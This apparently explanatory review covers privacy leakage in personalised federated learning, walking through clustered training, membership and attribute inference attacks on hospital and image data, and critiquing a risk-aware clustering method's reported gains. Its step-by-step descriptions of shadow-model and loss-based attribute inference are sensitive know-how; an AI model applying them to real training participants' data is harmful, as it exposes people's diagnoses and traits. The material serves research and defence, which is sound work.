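# Privacy leakage from personalised federated learning, and what fairness-focused methods left untested

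## How personalised federated learning works and who can see what

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many devices or institutions, without collecting the data in one place. A phone company can use it to improve its keyboards' word suggestions, and a group of hospitals can use it to predict which patients will fall ill. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results from all clients. Personalised federated learning gives each client, or each group of similar clients, its own model, because people and hospitals differ and a single model rarely suits them all.

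Clients keep their data, but they compute everything they send to the server from it, and the server uses these messages to build the finished models. Researchers have shown that the messages and models can reveal whether a particular person's record was used in training, what sensitive traits that person has and, at worst, the record itself. Other researchers have tried to make federated models fair, so that they work about equally well for every client or every demographic group. Both concerns apply to personalised models, because a model that fits a small group closely may serve that group better and also reveal more about it.

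### One round of federated averaging

Most of the field builds on an algorithm from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called it federated averaging. A group of HIV clinics makes a good example of how it runs. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, used the records of 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico to predict, among other things, who would die within a year. Privacy rules often stop sites in different countries from pooling such records. (These six belong to a consortium that had already done so; the researchers split the data up again by site to imitate a federation.)

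The model is a neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong its predictions are on a set of records, and training means nudging the parameters, over and over, in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction is the gradient, with its sign reversed. One round then goes like this:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients. With thousands of phones it picks a random fraction of them; with six clinics it can use them all.
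2. Each client starts from that model and makes several passes over its own records, adjusting the parameters after every small batch.
3. Each client sends back its new parameters, or the change in them. This is the client update.
4. The server averages the updates into a new global model, and the next round begins.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If wₖ(t+1) stands for the parameters that client k sends back in round t, then

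w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

where nₖ is the number of records at client k and n is the total. Over the whole cohort the Haitian site, with 13,456 patients, would have a weight of about 0.61. The smaller of the two Honduran sites has 283 patients and would have a weight of 0.013.

### Why one model does not fit everyone

Averaging works well when patients at different sites resemble one another. When they don't, local training moves each site's parameters towards whatever fits its own patients, and the average may suit none of them. A global model fits the "average client", as Tan, Yu and colleagues (2021) put it in *Towards Personalized Federated Learning*. Their example is a phone keyboard. People of different ages, languages and cultures use different words and emojis, so a suggestion that is useful to one user can be useless to another.

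How much accuracy clients lose by sharing one model depends on how much their data differ. In *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*, Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2020) gave each of 15 simulated clients pictures from only two of ten categories. Clients that trained alone reached 92.73% accuracy, compared with 57.12% for federated averaging. This set-up is extreme and favours local training, because each client only has to tell two categories apart.

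The damage is milder with real users, but it still occurs. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users. For 9.22% of them, the shared model was less accurate than one trained only on their own posts.

Clinical studies usually report an AUC. For a model that predicts death, this is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For death within a year, Jackson and colleagues' best federated method scored 0.758, compared with 0.747 for models trained at single sites. The Haitian site gained almost nothing because it has plenty of its own data and its epidemic differs from those in the other countries. When the researchers created artificial sites with very dissimilar patients,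 single-site models did better than federated ones. Federated training can also give slightly worse results at a real hospital. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, one of two hospitals scored 0.89 for prolonged intensive care on its own patients with its own model and 0.87 with the federated model.

### Ways to personalise

The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, in which a client trains the finished global model a little longer on its own data. Jackson and colleagues found that this often helped, though not on every task. Four other families of methods build personalisation into training.

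Clustered personalisation keeps one model per group of similar clients. In the algorithm from *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020), each client receives all the group models, picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data, and returns its update and its choice. Engineers still use variants of this algorithm, for instance in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026).

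Partial sharing splits the model's parameters into a shared part u and a personal part vᵢ. Client i trains both, sends only u to the server, and keeps vᵢ local. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022) found in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* that personalising a small part of the model gives most of the benefit of personalising all of it.

Another approach gives client i a full model wᵢ of its own but ties it to a global one, w₀. The client minimises

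Fᵢ(wᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖wᵢ − w₀‖²

where Fᵢ is the loss on its own data and the other term is a penalty for straying from the global model. In *Ditto* (2020), a fairness method of this type, setting λ to 0 gives purely local models, and a very large λ gives everyone the global model.

The last family gives each client its own mixture of the other clients' models. In *Personalized Cross-Silo Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2020), the server holds every client's model and sends each client a weighted average that favours the models most like its own. Zhang and colleagues instead let clients download several other clients' models individually and compute the weights themselves. The boundaries between families are loose. *FedPrism* (2026), for example, lets a client belong partly to several clusters.

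### Three places to look from

The server's operator sees the most. In plain federated averaging, the operator receives every client update separately, round after round, and knows which client sent it. Most studies assume an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what the messages reveal. For example, McMahan and colleagues noted in the original federated averaging paper that if a model represents a text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

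Another client normally receives only the average, but it can subtract last round's global model from this round's, then subtract its own contribution, to get the combined contribution of everyone else. With many clients, individual contributions are hard to distinguish in that total, but in a federation of two it is the other client's update. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar attack on text and location data in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

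Personalisation changes what other clients receive. A cluster model averages over fewer clients than a global model does. Zhang and colleagues send clients individual models rather than averages, and acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns. *The Diversity Bonus* (2024) gives the risk of leakage as one reason to send each client a single combined model instead. Huang and colleagues go further, stating that a client cannot infer anyone else's model because it gets only a weighted average. But with two clients and known weights, either one can work out the other's model by subtraction, and a mixture that puts nearly all its weight on one similar hospital is nearly that hospital's model.

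An outsider has only the finished model to query: a doctor at an unrelated clinic, say, who types in a patient's details and reads off a risk score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, call such people users. (Bai and colleagues use "outsider" for an eavesdropper who intercepts messages between clients and server, which is a different and better-informed position.)

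### What secure aggregation and differential privacy hide

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the client updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. Secure aggregation does not protect against other clients or the outsider, who already saw only the combined model, and Yu and colleagues point out that the final model may still leak training data. It also works poorly with some kinds of personalisation. In Huang and colleagues' method, the server must compare individual models to mix them, which it cannot do from a sum alone. When clients are grouped into clusters, the sum over a cluster with one member is that member's update.

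Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result. It is a mathematical guarantee about a randomised procedure M, here the training with noise added. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including your record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely (plus δ). With ε = 7, the factor is about 1,100, which is a very weak guarantee, though real attacks may fall well short of that limit. In practice, systems cap the size of each contribution and then add random noise.

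The guarantee can cover one record or one whole client. If the client is a phone, covering the client protects its owner. If the client is a hospital, covering single records protects each patient, while hiding the entire hospital would take a great deal of noise when there are only six hospitals. Who is protected also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after averaging, other clients and outsiders see only the noisy model, but the server operator has already seen the exact updates. If each client adds noise before sending anything, the protection holds against the server as well.

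Adding noise lowers accuracy by an amount that varies a lot. When Zhang and colleagues added noise on the client side, accuracy fell from 71.56% to 71.28% at ε = 6.89, but by more than five points at ε = 1.70. In Yu and colleagues' Reddit experiment, the share of users who would do better training a model alone rose from 9.22% to 21.16% when noise was added.

### Four attacks on one patient

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman treated at the smaller Honduran site would have a record with her age, sex, body mass index, a blood count and the way she probably acquired HIV.

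In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether her record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or most of it, from somewhere else. The ordinary figures in the record don't prove that she has HIV, but everyone in the training data has it, so learning that her record was included reveals her diagnosis.

Once membership inference has established that a record was used in training, source inference tries to identify which client held it. A correct answer reveals where the patient was treated, and so roughly where she lives. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, showed that the best guess is the client whose model has the lowest loss on the record. The server can make that comparison, but another client hardly can, because it sees only the averaged model.

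In attribute inference, the attacker tries to fill in a missing field in a person's record, such as how a patient acquired HIV. One way is to test each possible value and keep the one that the model fits best. Chen and colleagues describe a related attack, property inference, which recovers a fact about a training set as a whole, such as its composition. When the client is a phone whose data all come from one person, a fact about its training set is also a fact about its owner.

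In gradient inversion, the attacker takes a client update and searches for data that would have produced it, without already having a record. The attacker starts from random values, computes the update they would give, compares it with the real one, adjusts the values, and repeats. Chen and colleagues show images that an attacker recovered this way almost pixel for pixel. The attack works best on single updates computed from few records, so secure aggregation directly hinders it. Membership inference, by contrast, is possible from all three vantage points.

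Most of these attacks rely on overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training records better than new records of the same kind. Suppose the model gives a probability of 95% to what actually happened to a patient it trained on, and 60% to what happened to a similar patient it never saw. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.05 for the first patient and 0.51 for the second. An attacker who sets a threshold between those values and guesses that every record with a lower loss was in the training data will often be right. Hu and colleagues tied the success of source inference directly to overfitting of the clients' models, which they traced mainly to differences between the clients' data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) also lists differences between clients' data among the factors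 that increase the risk of membership inference.

This is a problem for personalisation, which is used because clients differ. It usually moves a model closer to one client's optimal local model, which fits that client's training data best and usually overfits them. Gradient inversion is the exception, because an update depends on the data whether or not the model overfits. McMahan and colleagues' word example would leak in the first round.

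### How to score an attack

Attack accuracy is the share of an attack's guesses that are correct, and it means little without the accuracy of guessing without the attack. For membership, random guessing is right 50% of the time when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. Hu and colleagues' attack identified the right client up to 67.1% of the time where chance was 10%, which is a strong result. But an accuracy of 65% would be weak among the six HIV sites, because answering "Haiti" every time would be right for 61% of the patients. Similarly, for attributes, always guessing "man" is right 80% of the time if 80% of the records belong to men.

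The AUC does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, and 0.5 again corresponds to chance.

AUC and best accuracy are both averages, so they can hide severe leakage about a few people. Suppose that, among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack identifies 20 members with certainty, because their records are so unusual that the model could fit them only by memorising them, and learns nothing about anybody else. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and its best accuracy is 51%, since it gets those 20 right and does no better than chance on the rest. Either number would make the attack look harmless, even though it reveals that those 20 people were members. A better report gives the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members, which here is 2% with no false positives.

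Averaging can also hide leakage from a whole client. If an attack succeeded on every patient at the small Honduran site and failed everywhere else, its accuracy over all six sites would rise from 50% to about 50.6%.

### Fair to whom

Client fairness means that the model performs about equally well for every client. Accuracies of 90% and 70% at two hospitals have the same average as 82% and 78%, but the second pair is fairer. Federated averaging is not designed to ensure fairness, since it weights clients by how much data they have. Personalisation does not guarantee it either. Pillutla and colleagues found that personalisation improved average performance but made some devices worse off, and that the standard remedies for overfitting did not fix the problem.

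Group fairness compares demographic groups, whichever client they belong to. Suppose a model flags patients for early follow-up because it expects them to fall ill. These are invented counts for 100 women and 100 men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fell ill | 40 | 20 |
| Fell ill and flagged | 32 | 16 |
| Stayed well | 60 | 80 |
| Stayed well and flagged | 6 | 16 |
| Flagged in total | 38 | 32 |

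Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of women and men. The model flags 38% of the women and 32% of the men, a gap of six points. Equal opportunity requires it to flag the same share of the women and men who fell ill. The model meets this criterion because it flagged 32 of 40 women and 16 of 20 men, both 80%. Equalised odds also requires equal false alarm rates among those who stayed well. The model fails this criterion because it flagged 6 of 60 women (10%) and 16 of 80 men (20%).

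If the model flagged only 8 of the healthy men, the false alarm rate would be 10% in both groups and equalised odds would hold. But the total number of men flagged would drop to 24, and the gap in demographic parity would widen from six points to fourteen. When two groups fall ill at different rates, a useful model generally cannot satisfy both measures, so any claim that a model is fair has to specify which measure it uses.

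No one in a federation holds all the training data. Chen and colleagues observe that a server usually needs to know how the data are distributed to correct for bias, so clients end up sending it more information than they otherwise would. They add that making the trained model perform equally well for a group with few records can mean overfitting those records, which makes the people in them easier to identify.

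## A model for each cluster of clients: small groups become easier to identify

A small group of clients with unusual data can gain a lot from a model of its own. But that model is trained on few records, so it overfits easily, and most membership attacks exploit overfitting. Clustered personalisation is useful for measuring this problem because a single training run produces separate models for large and small groups.

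### How IFCA sorts clients

Ghosh and colleagues named their clustering method the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, or IFCA. They designed it for clients who fall into groups that nobody has labelled in advance. Their example is phone users who read the news, some mainly for politics and others for sport or fashion. IFCA has to find the groups and train a model for each of them at the same time:

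1. The server creates k models with random parameters, where k is the number of clusters its operator expects.
2. In each round the server picks some of the clients and sends all k models to each of them.
3. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and chooses the model with the lowest loss.
4. The client trains the chosen model further on its own data.
5. The client sends back the new parameters together with the number of the cluster it chose.
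6. The server averages the parameters from all clients that reported the same number. This gives the new model for that cluster.

In symbols, client i chooses

ĵᵢ = argminⱼ Fᵢ(θⱼ)

where θⱼ stands for the parameters of model j and Fᵢ for the loss on client i's data. In the version that *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* uses, each client also reports how many records it has, and the server weights the average accordingly.

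The models start out random, so the clients' first choices are close to arbitrary. But if model 2 fits the politics readers slightly better, more of them choose it, their training makes it fit them better still, and the groups separate. Ghosh and colleagues proved that this works when each starting model is already fairly close to the ideal one for its group; in practice, they tried several random starts. But it can fail, and Yang, Li and colleagues (*Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing*, 2025) describe runs in which clients choose only some of the models and the others get hardly any training.

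The gains are large when the groups are clear. Ghosh and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and gave each of 4,800 clients 50 pictures that all had the same rotation. IFCA reached 94.20% accuracy, compared with 86.74% for one global model and 63.32% for models that clients trained alone. IFCA can lose its advantage on less tidy data. In *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata*, Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, with clients that differed in several ways. It scored 51.21%, compared with 54.42% for plain federated averaging.

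### Attacking the minority's model

Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm*, attacked IFCA's models with the shadow-model attack, which Shokri and colleagues had published in 2017. An attacker can always query a model with a record and look at the output. The difficulty is knowing what output to expect for a training record, since the attacker doesn't know any of the training records. The solution is to train imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker then knows exactly which records went into each imitation. An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025), sets out the steps:

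1. The attacker trains several shadow models and holds some records back.
2. The attacker queries the shadow models with both kinds of record, collects the confidence scores (the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers) and labels each set of scores "in" or "out". A further model, the attack model, learns to tell the two apart.
3. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes its scores to the attack model.

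Suppose the shadow models typically assign 98% probability to the right digit for pictures they trained on and 70% for other pictures. If the target model assigns 97% to the right digit for a picture, the attack model classifies that picture as "in".

The attack needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider can run it. Other clients have even more access in IFCA, because the server sends every cluster's model to every client that takes part in a round. A client in the majority therefore holds a complete copy of the minority's model.

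Jung and colleagues divided MNIST among 200 simulated clients, split into a majority and a minority group with different image distributions, and used IFCA to train a model for each cluster. When 10% of the clients were in the minority, membership inference attacks were 81% accurate on the minority's model and 51.5% accurate on the majority's, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on the minority's model fell to 63% with a 30% minority and to 52% with an even split. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had measured membership inference against clustered personalisation before.

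Because the minority has its own model, a correct guess that someone's record was in the training data also reveals that the record probably came from a client in the minority. A correct guess about a global model would not reveal this.

### Why fewer records leak more

Each training record shifts the model slightly towards itself, and the shift is larger when there are fewer records. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* for a simple classifier that averages the S training examples of each category and assigns a new example to the category with the most similar average.

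Adding one record to a category shifts that category's average by roughly 1/S of the distance between them. An attacker has to detect this shift against random variation, because the average also depends on which other records happened to be in the data. That variation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S. The ratio of the two is (1/S) ÷ (1/√S) = 1/√S, so an attacker's advantage halves when the number of records quadruples. Written out, with TPR for the share of members the attack catches and FPR for the share of non-members it wrongly flags,

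log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ · log S + constant

Tobaben and colleagues also found a steady decline of this kind in real image classifiers, which they built by fine-tuning large pre-trained networks.

Jung and colleagues' figures can be set beside this rule. Their attack accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so the advantage TPR − FPR equals twice the accuracy minus 1. In their main experiments each MNIST client held 250 pictures. If the same was true here, the figures are:

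| Pictures behind the model | Attack accuracy | Advantage | Advantage if it fell as 1/√S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10% minority) | 81% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 15,000 (30% minority) | 63% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 25,000 (even split) | 52% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 45,000 (90% majority) | 51.5% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The measured advantage falls much faster than the rule predicts, and almost disappears by 25,000 pictures. The comparison is loose because the rule describes the best possible attack on a simple classifier at a fixed rate of false alarms. Still, the gap suggests that a stronger attack might find leakage in the larger clusters that this one missed. The shadow-model attack learns one decision rule for all records, so it mostly detects overfitting across the whole training set. It can easily miss a few odd records in a model that otherwise generalises well. Tobaben and colleagues found that adequately protecting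 the most exposed records takes an extremely large dataset.

However, the 81% may partly reflect weak training. Jung and colleagues' MNIST models averaged 81.6% accuracy under IFCA across their experiments, while Ghosh and colleagues reached 94% or more in a different set-up. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that standard precautions against overfitting remove much of a leading attack's advantage without lowering the model's accuracy. Better-trained cluster models might leak less, though a small cluster would probably still leak more than a large one.

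### Letting clients choose a safer cluster

Jung and colleagues then proposed a modified algorithm, IFCA-MIR (the letters stand for membership inference robustness). The server attacks its own models. Every five rounds it trains three shadow models for each cluster on data it holds itself, which for MNIST means 10,000 pictures, and it computes an attack accuracy ℓ(θⱼ) for each cluster model. It then sends these risk scores to the clients along with the models. Client i picks the cluster with the lowest value of

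αᵢ · f(θⱼ) + βᵢ · ℓ(θⱼ)

where f(θⱼ) is the model's loss on a sample of the client's own data. The client sets the two weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With β = 0 this is the original IFCA.

Suppose a client has minority data, on which the minority's model has a loss of 0.50 and the majority's model has a loss of 0.70. The models' risk scores are 0.79 and 0.53 respectively. With equal weights on loss and risk, the totals are 0.645 for the minority's model and 0.615 for the majority's, so the client joins the majority, which has the lower total. If the client instead gives loss a weight of α = 0.7, the totals are 0.587 and 0.649, and it stays with the minority.

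The weights are hard to interpret because loss and attack accuracy are on different scales. A useful attack accuracy lies between 0.5 and 1. The loss of a ten-category classifier starts at about 2.3, the value for guessing, and falls towards 0. The same β can therefore have little effect early in training and a large effect later. Jung and colleagues do not report which weights their simulated clients used.

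The risk score is also only an estimate, because the server doesn't have the clients' records and so can't check which guesses about them are right. It has to use its own data, and the estimate becomes less accurate the less that data resembles the cluster's.

After choosing a model, each client trains it only to reduce its loss, as in IFCA. The method changes which clients train which model, but nothing in the training makes any model harder to attack, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot directly reduce the risk".

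### Fewer broken limits, a leakier minority model

The researchers compared the two algorithms on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits and letters. The groups differed in how far their characters were tilted or, for CIFAR-10, in the brightness of the photographs. These are the averages over all settings:

| | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, IFCA | 81.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
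| Model accuracy, IFCA-MIR | 79.7% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Attack accuracy on the majority's model, IFCA | 52.1% | 53.7% | 60.4% |
| Attack accuracy on the majority's model, IFCA-MIR | 53.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Attack accuracy on the minority's model, IFCA | 76.1% | 72.2% | 78.5% |
| Attack accuracy on the minority's model, IFCA-MIR | 79.1% | 73.3% | 79.2% |

IFCA-MIR lowers model accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points. On MNIST and FEMNIST, the group fairness gaps stayed close to zero under both algorithms. These small gaps are weak evidence about decisions that affect people, because recognising a rotated digit doesn't benefit anyone in particular.

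Jung and colleagues gave each simulated client a limit on attack accuracy, with the limits spread evenly between 50% and 80%, and counted a violation when the attack accuracy on a client's model exceeded its limit. IFCA-MIR produced up to 5.6 times fewer violations than IFCA. Their abstract describes this result more broadly, as a reduction in risk of up to 5.6 times.

The minority's model became easier to attack on all three datasets. On MNIST, attack accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.1%. The increases on the other two are small enough that they might be due to chance, but we would expect increases if clients left the minority's cluster, leaving fewer records to train its model. Jung and colleagues did observe clients leaving that cluster.

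The MNIST averages show how violations can fall while the models get no safer. Clients' limits are spread evenly from 50% to 80%, so an attack accuracy of 76.1% exceeds 87% of them, and one of 52.1% exceeds 7%. Under IFCA-MIR these shares rise to 97% and 10%, so the total number of violations can fall only because clients with strict limits move to the majority's cluster.

With 200 clients and a 15% minority, IFCA would break the limits of about 38 clients, including 26 of the 30 in the minority and 12 of the 170 others. If every minority client whose limit was at risk moved, about 20 violations would remain, a 1.9-fold reduction. The 5.6-fold reduction comes from the most favourable setting.

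Clients who move from the minority's cluster to the majority's are safer, but they get a model that fits them less well. Clients already in the majority avoid this trade-off because the model that fits them best is also the safest. Moving may also come too late, because a client that trained the minority's model for many rounds has already influenced it. An attacker might still detect the client's records in that model after the client leaves.

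Each departure also raises the risk for the clients who stay. Suppose 60 of the 200 clients start in the minority, and each leaves once attack accuracy exceeds its limit. At 63% attack accuracy, 26 of them leave. With 34 clients left, attack accuracy rises to perhaps 75%, judging by the first MNIST test, and all but about 10 leave. Attack accuracy for a model trained by 10 clients would be higher than the 81% measured for 20. That is above everyone's limit, so the remaining clients would leave too.

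The cluster didn't empty in the experiments, where clients also considered their loss. Jung and colleagues describe the clients who stayed as willing to accept more risk for accuracy, but they may not get that accuracy. With a 15% minority on CIFAR-10, the minority's model was less accurate under IFCA-MIR than under IFCA, because too few clients were left to train it. Jung and colleagues suggest rewarding privacy-sensitive clients for staying. A reward would not make the client who accepts it safer, but it would protect the others, because each client who stays makes everyone else's records a smaller share of the training data.

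Yang and colleagues go in the opposite direction and fill small clusters up. When a cluster has fewer than B updates in a round, the server moves randomly chosen updates into it from larger clusters. They designed this for training with differential privacy. The server adds the same amount of noise to each cluster's sum and then divides by the number of clients, so an average over 5 clients carries ten times as much noise as an average over 50. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, IFCA with noise added directly did worse at some privacy budgets than a single noisy model for everyone. The random transfers reduced the noise, at the price of mixing some wrong updates into the small clusters. (In 2023 Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi had themselves helped combine IFCA with noise, and other researchers try to even out the risk across clients.)

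IFCA-MIR also requires clients to trust the server completely, as Jung and colleagues point out. A single client's update, trained on 250 pictures, could reveal far more to the operator than the cluster average does. A dishonest operator could also send false risk scores to steer clients into the cluster of its choice. In the earlier version of the study, Jung and colleagues suggest that clients could run the attack themselves, without shadow models, using only their own local models and the models they receive. This takes extra computing, which hospitals could provide more easily than phones.

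### What 81% means for one person

An attack with 81% accuracy catches at least 62% of the members and wrongly flags at most 38% of the non-members. This is clear evidence of leakage, but it does not mean an attacker can be confident about any particular person. Suppose the attack catches 81% of members and wrongly flags 19% of non-members, and the attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the training data. The attack flags 81 members and 1,881 others, so only about 4% of the people it flags are members.

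Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that an attack's average accuracy can be misleading. They tested a simple attack, which treats records with a low loss as members of the training data, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members. The attack could therefore reliably identify some records that were not in the training data, but not records that were.

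"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" introduced LiRA, an attack designed to identify members (records the model trained on) with very few false alarms, such as one per thousand non-members. LiRA trains some shadow models with the record in question and others without it, then compares the target model's loss on that record with the losses from both sets. This accounts for records that are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. At low false alarm rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

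Jung and colleagues report only average accuracy, so their results do not show whether the minority's model lets an attacker identify anyone with near certainty, or whether the majority's model, at 51.5%, exposes a handful of unusual clients. Running LiRA on both models would help to answer this, but one run would not be enough. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* found that the records LiRA flags most confidently change considerably from one run to the next, though its overall ranking of records by risk remains informative.

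### What the cluster number gives away

All these attacks start from a trained model. IFCA also discloses information directly, because in every round each client tells the server which cluster it belongs to. This is part of the algorithm, so no experiment is needed to establish it. If the clusters correspond to politics, sport and fashion, the cluster number reveals what a person reads about. If the clusters in a health app separate users with diabetes from everyone else, the number reveals who has diabetes. The clusters don't need labels for this to happen, because the server's operator has all the models and can find out what distinguishes them by querying each one with test records.

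IFCA-MIR makes a client's cluster number more revealing in one respect. A client that reports cluster 2 for twenty rounds, then switches to cluster 1 when the risk scores arrive, has disclosed that its data resemble the minority's and that privacy risk influenced its choice. If it had joined the majority from the start, it would have hidden its group.

Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't solve this, because the server needs to know which updates to add together. Ben Ali and colleagues designed their clustering method to work with encryption. Each client encrypts a compact summary of its data, and the server only adds these summaries together. But clients still send their cluster number unencrypted.

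Yang and colleagues add noise to the number, but only on the server, whose operator has already seen it. The noise must also be strong enough to hide a whole client. *Fed-BRDECS* (2026) makes this point about a related method that sorts records instead of clients. In that method, each client reports how many of its records fall into each cluster. Noise that hides any single record barely changes the proportions, so the server still learns what kind of data the client has. Likewise, a client's choice of model in IFCA depends on all its data, so noise that masks one record will rarely change it.

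*EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) hides each client's cluster from the server. Each client encodes its update in a message that, in effect, has one slot per cluster, using the slot for its own cluster. It then masks the message with random values that cancel when the server adds up all the messages. The server obtains the total for each cluster, but the messages don't reveal which clients contributed to it. The message grows with the number of clusters, so with four clusters each client sends roughly four times as much data. The scheme also depends on a separate key centre to generate the codes used to encode the updates.

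## Inferring a sensitive attribute from one client's updates

The updates a client sends can reveal facts about individual people in its data, whereas its cluster number reveals something about the client as a whole. Suppose a hospital helps train a model that predicts patients' medical charges from their age, sex, body mass index, region, number of children and smoking status. The server's operator has the hospital's billing list, complete except for the smoking column, and wants to fill it in.

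Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, studied this kind of attack on regression models, which predict a number. Earlier work had concentrated on classification models, which pick a category. Their attacker already knows every attribute except the sensitive one for every record at the client, as well as the true value of the quantity that the model predicts. The attacker also sees the models that the client receives and returns in each round. A server operator has these models but would need another source for the records.

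### Matching the client's update

The older approach resembles gradient inversion, except that the attacker already has most of each record and searches only for the missing field. Lyu and Chen (2021), in *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, guess the missing value for every record at the client, compute the gradient that the completed records would produce, and compare it with what the client actually sent. In symbols, they look for the guesses s that maximise

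cos( g(s), w − w′ )

where w is the model that the client received, w′ is the model that it returned, and g(s) is the gradient at w for the known data completed with s. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The attacker adds up this score over several rounds. With 256 patients there are 2²⁵⁶ possible smoking columns, far too many to try, so the attacker lets each guess slide gradually between the possible values and moves all of them at once towards a better match.

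This works very well against small clients. On shopping records, Lyu and Chen inferred with 100% accuracy which customers had bought a particular product when the client held 50 records, and with 83% accuracy when it held 1,000. They also trained a predictor on 1,000 public shopping records without using the client's update. It was right 82% of the time for the larger client, so the update added only about one percentage point at that size.

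The signal weakens because the gradient is an average over records. With 1,000 records, changing the guess for one person moves the average a thousandth as much as it would if theirs were the only record, and wrong guesses about other people can offset the change. Federated averaging makes the comparison even less exact, because a client with 256 records and batches of 32 updates its model eight times in one pass over its data, while the attacker computes a single gradient at the model the client started from.

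Diana and colleagues tested this attack on US census records, with four clients training a small neural network and an attacker trying to infer each person's gender. When the client held more than 256 records, the attack was right 71% of the time if the network classified people as earning more or less than the median income. If the network predicted the income itself, the attack was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. With 64 records, the attack was right 60% of the time when the network predicted income.

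### Trying each value on a trained model

Regression is more exposed to a different attack, which needs a trained model instead of a gradient. For each record, the attacker computes the model's loss with "smoker" filled in and again with "non-smoker", then keeps the value with the smaller loss. Because the attacker tests each record separately, a large dataset doesn't hide individual people. The idea is older than federated learning. *Robust Privacy* (2026) credits it to a study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, in which an attacker inferred patients' genetic markers from the predicted dose and some background facts about them.

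For example, a linear model might predict medical charges in units of $40,000 and add 0.5, or $20,000, for smoking. For one patient, it predicts 0.20 if they don't smoke and 0.70 if they do, and their actual charge was 0.65. The squared errors are 0.2025 and 0.0025, so the attacker concludes that the patient smokes.

Diana and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for this attack on linear regression when the attribute has two possible values:

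accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E / θ²

E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data, and θ (0.5 in the example) is the weight on the sensitive attribute.

A patient's two predictions differ by θ. The attacker picks the wrong value only if the actual charge is at least as close to the wrong prediction as to the right one. The right prediction is then off by at least θ/2, so its squared error is at least θ²/4. At a client with S records, the squared errors add up to S · E, so at most 4SE/θ² records can have an error that large. The attacker therefore guesses wrong for at most a fraction 4E/θ² of the records.

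If E = 0.01, a typical prediction is off by about 0.1, or $4,000. The attack can guess wrong only when the squared error is at least 0.0625. With 1,000 patients the squared errors add up to 10, so at most 160 guesses can be wrong, and the attack is right for at least 84% of the patients.

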